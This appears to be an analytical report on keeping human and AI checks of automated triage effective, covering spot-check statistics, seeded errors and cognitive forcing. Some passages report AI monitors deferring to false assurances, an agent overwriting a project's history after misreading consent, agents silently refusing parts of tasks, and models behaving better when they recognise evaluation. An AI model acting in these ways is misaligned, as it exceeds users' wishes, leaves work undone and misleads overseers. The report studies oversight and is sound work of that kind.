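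Another objection is that better-aligned AI will need less oversight. One reply is that nobody has yet demonstrated alignment good enough for this, and that training on human preferences can't provide it if the raters have stopped looking closely. This reply is weaker when an AI monitor does the checking, since a monitor doesn't tire, though it has weaknesses of its own.

### AI monitors accept false reassurance too

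In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested whether language models question the evidence they receive from other software. The models looked for security flaws in short pieces of code, which came in pairs, one version with a flaw and the other with the fix. Each model also received notes from a program that analyses code. Some notes were true. Others falsely stated that a missing safety check was present, or that a check added by the fix was missing. The model had the code and could have tested either claim.

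Across 16,572 audits with 11 model configurations, notes that gave false assurances did more harm than notes that gave false warnings. Compared with true notes about the same operations, false assurances reduced the detection of real flaws by 11 percentage points for one model and by 13 to 19 points for four of seven models tested later. False warnings never significantly reduced accuracy and often improved it, because the model looked for the check and found it.

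People in Microsoft's phishing trial behaved similarly, missing nearly half of the attacks that the AI had cleared but rejecting nearly half of its wrong warnings. A warning gives a model or a radiologist something to inspect, unlike an all-clear. So human tiredness and workload don't seem to fully explain deference to an all-clear.

Liu and Gao found that instructions did not reliably fix the problem. The most promising one, which presented the assurances as claims to verify, failed when they repeated the test on new code. Having the model check each note in a separate step and then showing it which notes were wrong worked better. That raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points for one model. The gain for a second model was half as large and not statistically significant.

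The experiment used isolated functions and invented notes, so it doesn't measure how often a deployed monitor makes this mistake. But an agent's report that "all tests pass" is the same kind of assurance, and developers have some evidence that such material misleads monitors. Anthropic removes the agent's messages and tool outputs from the record before its auto mode classifier sees it, so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. When Anthropic put that material back, the classifier was worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's wishes. Anthropic thinks the longer record may also have contributed.

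Language models used as evaluators also tend to favour their own output. If they favour output from closely related models too, a monitor will be too lenient towards an agent from the same developer, though this is a guess.

### Where the comparison with alert triage breaks down

Much of the earlier evidence should apply to the human reviewers at the end of the chain. Very few cleared records contain a problem, reviewers get little feedback about misses, and newcomers who read only flagged cases may never learn what ordinary agent behaviour looks like. Nobody has yet measured this last effect in people who review AI agents. Several other features of the work have no close equivalent in a SOC or a clinic.

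The most important change is probably that the monitor and the system it watches can make the same mistake. Anthropic and OpenAI both use their own models to monitor their own models, whereas an AI that sorts phishing emails has nothing in common with the emails. When Anthropic examined the harmful actions that its classifier had allowed, it found that the classifier had usually detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. In one case, a user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent tried to overwrite the project's history. The agent had presumably also taken the request as consent.

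The user could catch that error easily, because only the user knows what the request meant. Allegheny's call screeners had a similar advantage over their risk score. But a researcher who reads the record days later has only the ambiguous words that the monitor had. Moving people from approving actions to reviewing records saves them a lot of time but takes away the information that made them useful.

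Records of agents' work can also be far too long to read properly. Dissanayake's participants needed almost 11 minutes to find and fix a defect in one short function, and agents now work for hours. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Omissions are especially easy to overlook in a long record. Webull reports that Claude agents at Anthropic refused parts of a task and nobody noticed until a manual review three days later.

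A reader short of time will turn to a summary, probably written by another model. Developers can remove an agent's explanations from what the monitor sees so that they don't sway it, but nothing similar protects a person who reads the monitor's own explanation. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which explanations increased misplaced trust. The human check then depends on the monitor's account being accurate, which the reader can verify only by going back to the record.

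People also often disagree about the right answer. A biopsy can settle whether a patient has cancer, but whether an agent exceeded its instructions may be a matter of opinion. Trębacz and colleagues note that when their reviewing agent let through an artificial attack, researchers often agreed that the action wasn't serious enough to block. Real examples are scarce too. To test its classifier, Anthropic had only 52 real actions that went beyond users' wishes. The classifier missed 17% of them, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

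When people can't supply the correct answers, developers tend to get them from another model. Anthropic used a model to grade real sessions that its safety system had flagged, and it found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. If the grader misses the same kinds of harm as auto mode's classifier, the 2.4% figure won't include them. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

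Finally, an AI agent or monitor may behave differently when it recognises a test, whereas a mammography tool scores a planted scan as it would any other. Savvy Monk reports that METR, an independent organisation that reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, was mainly concerned about models' awareness of being evaluated. An agent that behaves better in tests makes harmful actions look rarer than they are. A monitor that recognises planted errors might examine them more closely than ordinary records. Its measured hit rate would then be too high, and human reviewers would have more missed errors to catch than planned.

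## How much assurance can a human spot check give?

A spot check of a few hundred cleared cases can reveal that an AI is failing badly, but when misses are rare it will usually find none, even if they are serious. It is better for estimating how often the AI goes wrong than for catching a particular failure. In both uses, the result depends on what share of the AI's misses reviewers recognise when they see them, which few organisations know.

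The sample has to include cases the AI cleared. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that reading only flagged cases can't put any useful limit on what the AI has missed. If two streams have the same flagged cases, but every cleared case is harmless in one and an attack in the other, people who read only the flagged cases will reach the same conclusion about both streams.

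### The chance of finding a miss

Let p be the share of cleared cases that are really harmful, and s the reviewer's hit rate on those cases. If a team picks one cleared case at random, the chance that it is harmful and the reviewer recognises it is p·s. The chance that it reveals nothing is 1 − p·s, and the chance that n cases all reveal nothing is (1 − p·s)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one miss is therefore

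1 − (1 − p·s)ⁿ

Veterinary scientists use the same formula to judge whether cattle are free of an infection, as Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) explain in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches*. In their version, s is the share of infected animals that a test detects.

In the earlier example, the AI cleared 9,000 alerts that contained five attacks, so p is about 0.056%. A reviewer who recognised every attack would have only about a 16% chance of finding one in a sample of 300. Real reviewers would do worse because they miss some of the attacks they review. In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts recognised 83% of the planted misses when they had no AI verdict and 54% when they saw the wrong one. At those rates, the chance falls to 13% and 9% respectively. Both recognition rates come from one trial with emails, so analysts' rates on other alerts may differ.

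The formula treats the cleared cases as an endless stream. That is accurate enough for 300 alerts out of 9,000, but it understates the chance of success when the sample uses up much of the pool. In a pool of N alerts with m attacks, each attack has a chance of s·n/N of being in the sample and being recognised. The chance of finding at least one is then approximately

1 − (1 − s·n/N)ᵐ

Setting this to 95% gives the sample sizes in the table. (For a hit rate of 0.54, the first formula would require 9,980 alerts, more than the pool contains.) The last two columns apply when the reviewer reads 300 alerts and finds nothing.

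| Reviewer's hit rate (s) | Chance that 300 alerts reveal an attack | Alerts to read for a 95% chance | Upper bound on p after a clean 300 | Attacks that bound allows in 9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 4,060 | 1.0% | About 90 |
| 0.83 | 13% | 4,890 | 1.2% | About 110 |
| 0.54 | 9% | 7,510 | 1.85% | About 165 |

A more sophisticated procedure can't avoid most of this reading unless the team already knows something about where the attacks are. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari consider any method that can rule out a given number of misses wherever they are, including methods that use earlier results to choose the next case. Suppose a team wants to rule out five or more attacks among the 9,000 alerts, and accepts a 5% risk of passing a pool that contains them and a 5% risk of failing to pass a pool that contains none. Even with perfect reviewers, it would have to read at least 1,620 alerts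 on average when the pool is clean.

The formulas also leave out false alarms. Meletis and colleagues note that animal-health programmes usually assume there are none, because officials investigate every positive test until they have confirmed or dismissed it. For a SOC, that follow-up could be most of the work. At the phishing trial's false-alarm rates on cleared emails, analysts would flag about 40 emails in a sample of 300 if they saw the AI's verdict and about 105 if they didn't. In most samples, none of the flagged emails would be an attack.

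### What a clean sample rules out

When a sample turns up nothing, the useful question is how high p could be without making that result surprising. The usual convention is to find the value at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p·s)ⁿ = 0.05

For small values of p·s, the logarithm of the left side is close to −n·p·s, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The 95% upper bound is therefore

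p ≈ 3/(n·s)

With a perfect reviewer, this becomes 3/n, often called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had seen no complications in a series of operations and might conclude there was no risk. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that anyone reading a report of zero harms should ask how many patients the researchers studied (n) and how thoroughly they looked (s).

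If a perfect reviewer finds no attacks in a sample of 300 cleared alerts, the upper bound on the share of cleared alerts that are attacks is 1.0%. That allows about 90 attacks among the 9,000 cleared alerts, although the true number in the example is five. The AI flagged 95 attacks, so its hit rate could be as low as 95 ÷ (95 + 90), or 51%. If the reviewer's hit rate is 0.54, the AI could have caught only a little over a third of the attacks. A small share of the cleared alerts can be a large share of the attacks, so a team that wants to know the AI's hit rate also needs to know how many attacks the AI caught.

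Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns that small samples which find nothing can give the misleading impression that a search missed nothing. A small sample can also lead to an overestimate. One attack among 300 alerts would suggest a rate of 0.33%, six times the true rate, and a sample of that size cannot produce an estimate between zero and 0.33%.

Lawyers have the same problem when software selects which documents to hand over in a lawsuit. Grossman and Cormack (2021) argue in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* that even a sample of 2,400 documents gives only a coarse estimate of the share of relevant documents found. They think such a sample can expose a major failure but can't guarantee success.

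The probability that p is below the bound depends on what the team had reason to believe before the check, so it isn't necessarily 95%. Suppose a manager thinks the AI is equally likely to have missed five attacks this week or, because it has got worse, 20. If a perfect reviewer checks a sample of 300 and finds no attacks, the probability that the AI missed only five rises from 50% to 62%. If the reviewer has a hit rate of 0.54, it rises to 57%.

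### A year of weekly checks

Repeated samples are much more informative. If the 9,000 alerts are one week's output and the team reviews 300 every week, it will read 15,600 in a year. Assuming five missed attacks a week, a perfect reviewer would find about nine that year on average, and a reviewer with a hit rate of 0.54 would find about five. Either would have at least a 99% chance of finding one or more.

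Nine finds would give an estimated miss rate of 0.058%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.026% to 0.11%, or between two and ten missed attacks a week. If the weaker reviewer found five, dividing by 0.54 would give nearly the same estimate but a wider interval, from about two to 12 a week. If the year's checks had found no attacks, the upper bound would be under two a week for the perfect reviewer and just over three for the weaker one. A manager could use any of these figures to decide whether the AI should keep closing cases alone.

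The checks would do much less to stop attacks. The AI would miss 260 over the year, and the perfect reviewer would leave about 251 of them undiscovered. Each missed attack has a 3.3% chance of being sampled and recognised by the perfect reviewer, or 1.8% by a reviewer with a hit rate of 0.54. Reviewers can estimate a rate from a sample because the sampled cases resemble the rest, but they can correct only the cases they check.

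The work is practical only if each review is quick. Analysts in the phishing trial spent about two minutes on an email, and at that rate 300 reviews a week take about ten hours. The median full investigation in Kohgadai's survey took 45 minutes, and at that rate the same reviews take 225 hours, enough to occupy nearly six analysts full time.

Pooling also assumes that the AI stays the same. If its hit rate fell from 95% to 80%, it would miss 20 attacks a week instead of five. In ten weeks, a perfect reviewer would expect to find 6.7 of the missed attacks instead of 1.7, a difference the team would probably notice. A reviewer with a hit rate of 0.54 would expect to find 3.6 instead of 0.9, and the team might need several more months to be sure. An average over the whole year would partly hide a fall in the autumn. Animal-health programmes can combine test results from different periods, but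 they allow for the chance that an infection has arrived since the earlier tests. A SOC would similarly need to allow for software updates and new kinds of attack.

Reviewers shouldn't use the same sample both to improve the AI and to certify it. Suppose they find nine misses, and engineers adjust the AI until it flags all nine. The AI now has no misses in that sample, but only because the engineers adjusted it to fit those cases. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari require a fresh sample after any such change, so a team that keeps improving its system has to review a new sample each time.

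Samples are also worth less if they contain many similar cases. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, describes a correction for animals that researchers select in groups, such as cows from one herd:

D = 1 + (b − 1) × ρ

Here b is the number taken from each group and ρ measures how alike members of a group are, from 0 to 1. Dividing the sample size by D gives the number of independent cases that would be equally informative. If a team reviewed alerts in batches of ten from the same detection rule, and ρ were 0.2, D would be 2.8. The year's 15,600 alerts would then be as informative as about 5,600 independent ones. Picking each alert at random from the whole pool avoids this loss.

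### Estimating the reviewers' hit rate

The value of s matters as much as the sample size, because doubling either has the same effect on the bound. Gan and Gan suggest using seeded errors to estimate s when natural errors are too rare. The team plants these errors among cases it has otherwise verified, then counts how many the reviewers find and how many false alarms they raise.

Suppose reviewers find 27 of 50 seeded attacks. The estimate of s is then 54%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 39% to 68%. A clean sample of 300 would give an upper bound between about 1.5% and 2.6%, depending on the true value of s within that interval. To keep the combined risk of error at 5%, the team can allow 2.5% for the sample and 2.5% for the lower limit of s. This raises the bound to 3.1%, or about 280 attacks among the 9,000 alerts. Seeding 200 attacks instead of 50 would narrow the interval for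 s to roughly 47–61% if reviewers again found 54% of them.

That interval covers only the luck of the draw. The estimate can also be wrong because seeded errors differ from real ones. Spread over a year of weekly checks, 50 seeded attacks would make up 0.32% of the sample, about six times the share of real attacks. If the team put all 50 into one week's sample of 300, they would be one case in seven. People find a larger share of targets when targets are common, so either test could exaggerate how well reviewers do on ordinary days. Planting fewer errors avoids this but makes the estimate less precise. (Seeding may also affect how attentive reviewers are, which is a separate reason to do it.)

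People can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of, and Gan and Gan point out that seeded cases measure detection of only the seeded types. The 54% figure from the phishing trial has this limitation. Bono also had only ten seeded attacks, shared among 56 analysts who saw the AI's verdicts. Another ten emails might have given a noticeably different figure, even with the same analysts.

Grossman and Cormack argue that when reviewers know or can guess the earlier decision on a document, the resulting estimate can be wrong by any amount. They compare such reviewers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from people who knew the answers. If a SOC shows reviewers the AI's verdict in its weekly spot check but hides it in the seeded test, the hit rate from the test won't apply to the weekly check.

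Some work may have no agreed answers to measure reviewers against. Grossman and Cormack estimate that if one legal expert read an entire document collection, they would find about 65% of the documents that a second expert, judging independently, considered relevant. Reviewers who decide whether an AI agent exceeded its instructions may disagree about as often. A low measured hit rate could then reflect disagreement over the standard as well as carelessness.

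### When reviewers miss what the AI misses

A single value of s does not show differences between kinds of attack. The assurance from a spot check depends on the average hit rate on the attacks the AI missed, which are not a random sample of all attacks.

Suppose four of the five attacks in the cleared alerts leave the same traces as ordinary activity, so reviewers never recognise them, while the fifth is a familiar kind that they recognise 83% of the time. The average hit rate is 0.83 ÷ 5, or about 0.17. Reviewers who read a sample of 300 alerts have less than a 3% chance of finding any attack. If they read all 9,000, they would probably find the familiar attack but would still miss the other four.

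The team might not notice the problem. If it had seeded only familiar attacks, it would have measured a hit rate of 0.83 and concluded from a clean sample that at most 1.2% of cleared alerts were attacks. With the correct average, the bound is 6%. If the average were as low as 0.01, the bound would be 3 ÷ (300 × 0.01), or 100%, so a clean sample would not rule out any rate of attacks.

Anthropic's test of permission requests gives some idea of how large this effect can be. Testers blocked 15% of the dangerous commands that the AI classifier also blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. A team that estimated its reviewers' hit rate from dangerous commands the classifier blocked would have overestimated their hit rate on the ones it allowed about threefold. After 300 clean records, the team would have calculated an upper bound of about 7%, when the correct bound was nearer 20%.

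Overlap isn't always that severe. In the British mammography study, which measured s directly on real misses, s was 71% when readers worked without the AI and 39% when they saw its output. A clinic with readers like these that hid the AI's output would get nearly twice as much information from a spot check of the same size.

The safest seeded errors for this purpose are therefore past cases that the AI got wrong. A SOC could collect attacks that came to light in other ways, such as through a customer's complaint or a later investigation, and return them to the stream disguised as new cases. This sample would still favour attacks that somebody eventually noticed. It would also need regular updating, because s may fall as the AI improves. Once engineers fix the AI's obvious mistakes, the remaining misses will probably be the ones that look most harmless to people as well.

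Hiding the AI's verdict doesn't make reviewers fully independent. Gan and Gan give the example of a reviewer and a second model that both rely on the same incorrect reference material. In a SOC, that material could be an outdated list of approved software. Both the reviewer and the model would pass a malicious program on the list, and repeating the review with the same list wouldn't catch it.

A team with no real misses to test with may be tempted to guess s. Meletis and colleagues describe the danger of this in animal health, where experts often estimate a test's sensitivity by judgement. If an infection later slips through, people can always blame bad luck, because nobody claimed the test was perfect. One missed attack is equally weak evidence against a SOC's assumed hit rate of 0.83, so the team may keep using the wrong number for years.

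### Random and risk-based samples

Animal-health programmes often test the animals most likely to be infected, a method called risk-based sampling. A SOC could do the same by reviewing the cleared alerts the AI was least confident about. Suppose the 900 lowest-confidence alerts, out of 9,000, contain three of the five attacks. The table gives the chance of finding at least one attack with 300 reviews.

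| How the team chooses 300 alerts | Hit rate of 1 | Hit rate of 0.54 |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all 9,000 | 16% | 9% |
| All from the least confident 900 | 70% | 45% |
| 200 from the least confident 900 and 100 from the rest | 54% | 33% |

Targeting is clearly better at catching attacks here. Even if the AI's confidence were unrelated to its errors, 300 targeted alerts would catch about as many attacks on average as 300 chosen at random. But if the attacks were among the alerts that the AI cleared most confidently, a fully targeted sample would have no chance of finding them. An attacker who learned how the team chose its cases could design attacks that the AI would clear with high confidence.

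A targeted sample also can't support a bound for the whole pool. If the team reads none of the other 8,100 alerts, it knows no more about them than a team that reads only flagged cases. Splitting the sample between the two groups helps, but even if a perfect reviewer reads 100 alerts from the larger group and finds no attacks, the upper bound for that group is still 3%, or about 240 attacks. Random sampling of all 9,000 gives a tighter bound for the same effort.

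Teams that mix the two methods have to weight the results. In the split sample, each low-confidence alert represents 4.5 alerts and each of the others represents 81. Dividing the number of attacks found by 300 would make the AI look much worse than it is, because the team deliberately looked where attacks were most common.

Risk-based sampling also depends on the SOC keeping a record of which verdicts were doubtful, which the university analysts often deleted from their tickets.

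## Which measures keep the human check working?

An organisation learns more from a spot check when reviewers catch a high share of the AI's errors, and several measures are supposed to raise that share. Hiding the AI's verdict from reviewers has the clearest rationale, but it helps much less if they can change their answer after seeing the verdict. Deliberately planting errors helps reviewers find the kinds of error that were planted. Warnings are easy to issue but unreliable, and explanations sometimes make reviewers trust a wrong verdict more. Aviation and nuclear regulators require regular practice, though there is little evidence on how much skill their rules preserve.

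### Hiding the verdict until the reviewer has decided

Automation bias depends on people seeing the machine's answer, so an obvious remedy is to make them decide before they see it. This is one form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts the habit of accepting advice without thinking.

Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forms of cognitive forcing online with 199 people. Participants looked at a picture of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested a replacement, but in a quarter of the meals it picked the wrong ingredient to replace. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Under cognitive forcing, participants either answered first and could revise after seeing the suggestion, had to click a button to see it, or had to wait 30 seconds for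 it.

| Choice of ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, across all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Same as the AI's, when the AI was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy that people lost by seeing its suggestion. The three forms of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a short wait.

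Forcing also seems to have made people reject some good advice, since overall accuracy barely changed even though people did better when the AI was wrong. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people were correct about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. On those rough figures, forcing would lower overall accuracy if the AI were wrong in fewer than about one in five cases. Most triage systems should be wrong less often than that, so forcing makes sense mainly where accepting a wrong verdict does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

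*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes the most effective forcing designs as often frustrating or cumbersome. Buçinca's participants, however, rated the forcing designs as only slightly more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64) and weren't significantly less willing to use them. But people who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. An organisation that chooses its tools by user satisfaction could therefore end up with tools whose advice people check least.

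Later trials are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 participants judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on those judgements. The designs did least for participants who don't much enjoy effortful thinking.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a more direct test of having reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms with AI ratings, and the researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the ratings by one category. When the radiologists saw the rating before deciding, the wrong ratings swayed them in 36% of cases. When they saw it after recording their own answer, they switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one in 34%. So an independent first answer offers little protection if the reviewer can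 then replace it. A safer arrangement would keep the first answer and send any disagreement to somebody else.

The AI shouldn't see the person's answer either. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of AI in diagnosis, compared an AI that gave its opinion before the clinician with one that gave it afterwards. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's answer included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI went second and 3% when it went first. Its agreement when it went second was therefore weak evidence that the clinician was right. The trial also suggests that professionals don't necessarily dislike deciding first, since at least 95% of clinicians in both groups said they would use the tool in their daily work.

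Hiding the AI's verdict slows analysts down and produces more false alarms. In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts who saw no verdict took about a third longer on each harmless email and wrongly suspected more than twice as many. Few teams could work through a whole queue that way. Hiding the verdict is more practical in a spot check, which covers only a few hundred cases. The results of a spot check are also hard to interpret if the reviewers have already seen the AI's answer.

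### Seeded errors at airports

Airports use seeded errors because real weapons are so rare in baggage that screeners get little practice at finding them and almost no feedback. Their system, threat image projection, adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who reports the threat learns immediately that it was a test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that many airports also judge screeners by the share of these images they detect. Under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

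Laboratory evidence suggests that seeding can raise detection as well as measure it. In one experiment by Becker and colleagues, students searching for letters found 74.4% of the rare targets when the researchers mixed in seeded ones, compared with 68.7% without them. False alarms didn't increase. The students improved even without feedback on the seeded targets, so seeding probably works mainly by making targets seem less rare. However, feedback seemed to help with a type of target that the researchers seeded only occasionally.

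Seeding only one type of target made people no better at finding the other type. The benefit also took a lot of seeding, with a planted target in a quarter of the displays in that part of the experiment. To match that rate, a SOC that reviews 300 cleared alerts a week would have to add 100 seeded ones, increasing its review work by a third. If the result carried over, the team's hit rate would rise by about six percentage points, but only for the kinds of attack it had planted.

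There is less public evidence from airports. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted threat image projection, compared with those that hadn't, and screeners found the work more engaging. But American performance data are classified, so outsiders can't check how large the benefit is or which settings work best.

Seeded errors also have to look real. Screeners at the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied caught 88% of the projected threats. When 51 of the screeners examined a sample of the images, they rated 34% as showing a visible flaw or an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found these problems in 65% of the images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with the threat in a bag. The screeners were looking for flaws, so they may notice fewer on a normal shift. Still, a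 hit rate that includes obvious fakes will overstate how well people find real threats. A planted cyberattack could have the same weakness if, for example, its timestamps didn't match the surrounding logs.

An organisation also has to use the results. In 2016 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that airports had not been sending their threat-projection results to the national database as the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) required. TSA officials also told GAO that they did not systematically analyse test results for national trends. According to GAO, covert tests by government inspectors in 2017 still found deficiencies in screeners' performance despite years of seeding, though screeners might have done worse without it.

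### Required practice

Rules that require practice guard against deskilling. American reactor operators who fall short of their quarterly minimum of shifts must complete 40 hours of supervised shift work before they resume, as Gan and Gan explain. Every licensed operator also takes an operating test and practises specified abnormal events each year, on a simulator where necessary. An airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days.

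The operating test matters because the shift and landing requirements only count activity and don't show how well somebody would perform if the automation failed. Three landings also give little practice in the mental tasks that pilots found hardest in Casner's simulator study.

Regulators can find it hard to know whether manual practice is happening at all. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), citing an increase in manual handling errors, encouraged airlines to include more manual flying in their operations and training. In 2016 the Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots stayed proficient at manual flying and was poorly placed to determine how often they did it. A SOC could easily make the same mistake by encouraging analysts to work without the AI now and then but not recording whether they do.

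None of this evidence shows how large the effect is. Pilots with more recent practice fly more accurately in simulators, but the studies didn't randomly assign pilots to practise, and they don't show what would happen if regulators changed the minimum practice required. The case for practice is somewhat stronger in baggage screening. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* cites several studies showing that screeners need repeated computer-based training to keep their detection rates high, and international rules require this training.

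In seven eight-hour shifts a quarter, the minimum for reactor operators, an analyst could complete about 75 full investigations at 45 minutes each. That is more than a tenth of a full-time job, although some of the time would go on alerts that somebody had to investigate anyway. Practice could also use old cases whose outcomes the SOC knows, which would give analysts the feedback they rarely get from current alerts. Gan and Gan cite research in medical education in which deliberate practice on simulations taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training.

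Spot checks can also serve as practice. When analysts review alerts the AI has cleared, with its verdict hidden, they check the AI and practise judging ordinary network activity unaided. They would see hardly any attacks, so the team would have to add seeded ones.

Mitchell and colleagues propose related measures for people who oversee AI agents, including rotating staff and training them to recognise their own fatigue. Both are plausible, but the paper doesn't test them.

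### Explanations that people can check

An explanation is supposed to help a reviewer notice a wrong verdict, but it can also make that verdict more convincing. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which explanations did not significantly change how well people and AI performed together.

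A 2024 Microsoft review of about 50 papers is more positive about explanations designed for verification, first-person statements of uncertainty and AI self-critiques. The findings are compatible because an explanation that points to evidence saves the reviewer work, unlike one that only argues for the verdict. But statements of uncertainty don't always help. In Buçinca's experiment, adding the AI's confidence level to its explanation made no significant difference.

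In the study of six breast radiologists, wrong AI ratings swayed the radiologists less often when they also saw heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the AI. When they saw the rating before deciding, it swayed them in 18% of cases with heatmaps and 36% without. The reduction was about the same when they saw the rating afterwards. But the radiologists always used the heatmaps in the last of three rounds, at least a month apart, so they had already read the same mammograms twice. The researchers had also created the errors by altering the AI's ratings. If the heatmaps still reflected the original analysis, they may have contradicted the altered ratings, whereas a heatmap for a real error would tend to support the wrong rating.

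Cleared cases are harder to explain because there may be nothing to highlight. The university SOC's screenshots let analysts confirm what the AI had found, but not check whether it had looked in the right place. A more useful explanation of a "harmless" verdict might list the logs, accounts and time periods the AI searched, and note any that were unavailable. An analyst who knew the network could then spot a gap in a few seconds. This suggestion follows from the finding about effort, but none of these studies tested it.

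### Warnings, visible failures and accountability

Vicente and Matute tested whether a short warning would stop people following bad advice. In three experiments, volunteers decided whether tissue samples showed a fictitious disease by judging whether there were more dark or light cells. A simulated AI gave recommendations that were always wrong for one kind of sample. The table shows how often people misclassified those samples while the AI was on.

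| Experiment | What the warning said | Errors with the warning | Errors without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% of the AI's recommendations are wrong | 13% | 29% |
| 1 | 80% of the AI's recommendations are correct | 20% | 29% |
| 2 | AI can be biased and make mistakes | About 17% | About 30% |
| 3 | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 32% | 35% |

The first two experiments suggest that a warning of a sentence or two can prevent a good share of the errors. The third used the same general warning as the second and found almost no benefit while the AI was on. Participants in the third experiment who worked without the AI misclassified only 4% of the same samples, so seeing the AI's wrong answers caused far more errors than the warning prevented.

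Vicente and Matute's third experiment had a more hopeful result after the AI was switched off. People who had used it without a warning still made the same mistake on 24% of the relevant samples, compared with 15% for those who had read the warning and 6% for those who had never used the AI. The experiments lasted only about 15 minutes, so it isn't clear how long the habit or the warning's protection would last.

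In the first experiment, people who received no information about the AI's accuracy estimated its error rate at 22%. Theirs was the closest of the three groups' estimates to the true rate of 17%, yet they followed the AI's bad advice most often. Knowing how often a system fails apparently isn't enough to keep people from following its bad advice. Telling reviewers where it fails might help more, for example that it tends to clear attacks when one type of log is missing.

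People become more careful when they see the AI make a mistake. Vicente and Matute cite studies in which early failures made users less willing to follow its advice, though such failures can also make them reject good advice. The effect may also be brief, since it seemed to fade after a single correct task in the study of programmers and silent defects. If that small result holds up, one dramatic failure at a training session won't keep people alert for long, and a team would do better to spread its seeded errors through the year.

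There is less evidence on accountability. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which recording people on video improved their detection overall, seemingly because they tried harder, but they still missed more targets when targets were rare. Participants in workshops by Faas and colleagues wanted to know exactly what they were responsible for when they oversaw an AI, but the researchers didn't measure whether knowing this helped them find errors.

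The case of the accounting firm suggests that accountability also can't replace skill. An analyst who no longer understands the work might escalate every doubtful alert to avoid blame, which would bring back the backlog.

### Removing people from checks that add little

Some human checks contribute so little that the best measure is to stop doing them and use the time elsewhere. In an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), the AI was more accurate than 78% of the 227 radiologists, but giving them its predictions didn't improve their average performance. Part of the problem was that they gave the predictions too little weight, which is the opposite of automation bias. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless people can correct such mistakes, it is better to give most cases either to a radiologist or to the AI, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance.

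Several breast-screening programmes have tried replacing one of the two human readers with AI. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes a trial in which AI replaced the second radiologist. This halved the number of independent human readings, and the programme found about as many cancers as before, but 38% more cases went to arbitration because the readers disagreed. In another evaluation, total human readings fell by 41% and arbitration rose by 11%. The programmes therefore moved some of the removed work to cases where a person's judgement could change the result.

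Replacing a human reader with AI doesn't always improve accuracy. In the paper's test, using AI as the first reader reduced the accuracy of final decisions from 85.0% to 80.8%, because the AI raised more false alarms at the threshold the researchers had chosen.

The earlier example of 9,000 cleared alerts, five of them attacks, shows how a SOC could make this decision. If analysts spend one minute confirming each "harmless" verdict, they use 150 hours, enough for 200 full investigations. Suppose the team instead investigates 200 alerts chosen at random from the 900 about which the AI was least confident, and three of the five attacks are among those 900. It would find an average of 0.67 attacks, assuming analysts always recognise an attack in a full investigation. The one-minute confirmations would find more only if analysts recognised more than about 13% of the attacks they saw.

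Some checks fall below that level. The testers in Anthropic's permission experiment blocked only 5% of the dangerous commands that the AI classifier had allowed. By contrast, analysts in the phishing trial caught 54% of the attacks that the agent had apparently cleared. They spent nearly two minutes on each email, but catching about a quarter of the attacks would have been enough to justify that time. On these figures, a team should consider dropping routine approval clicks well before it stops reviewing emails.

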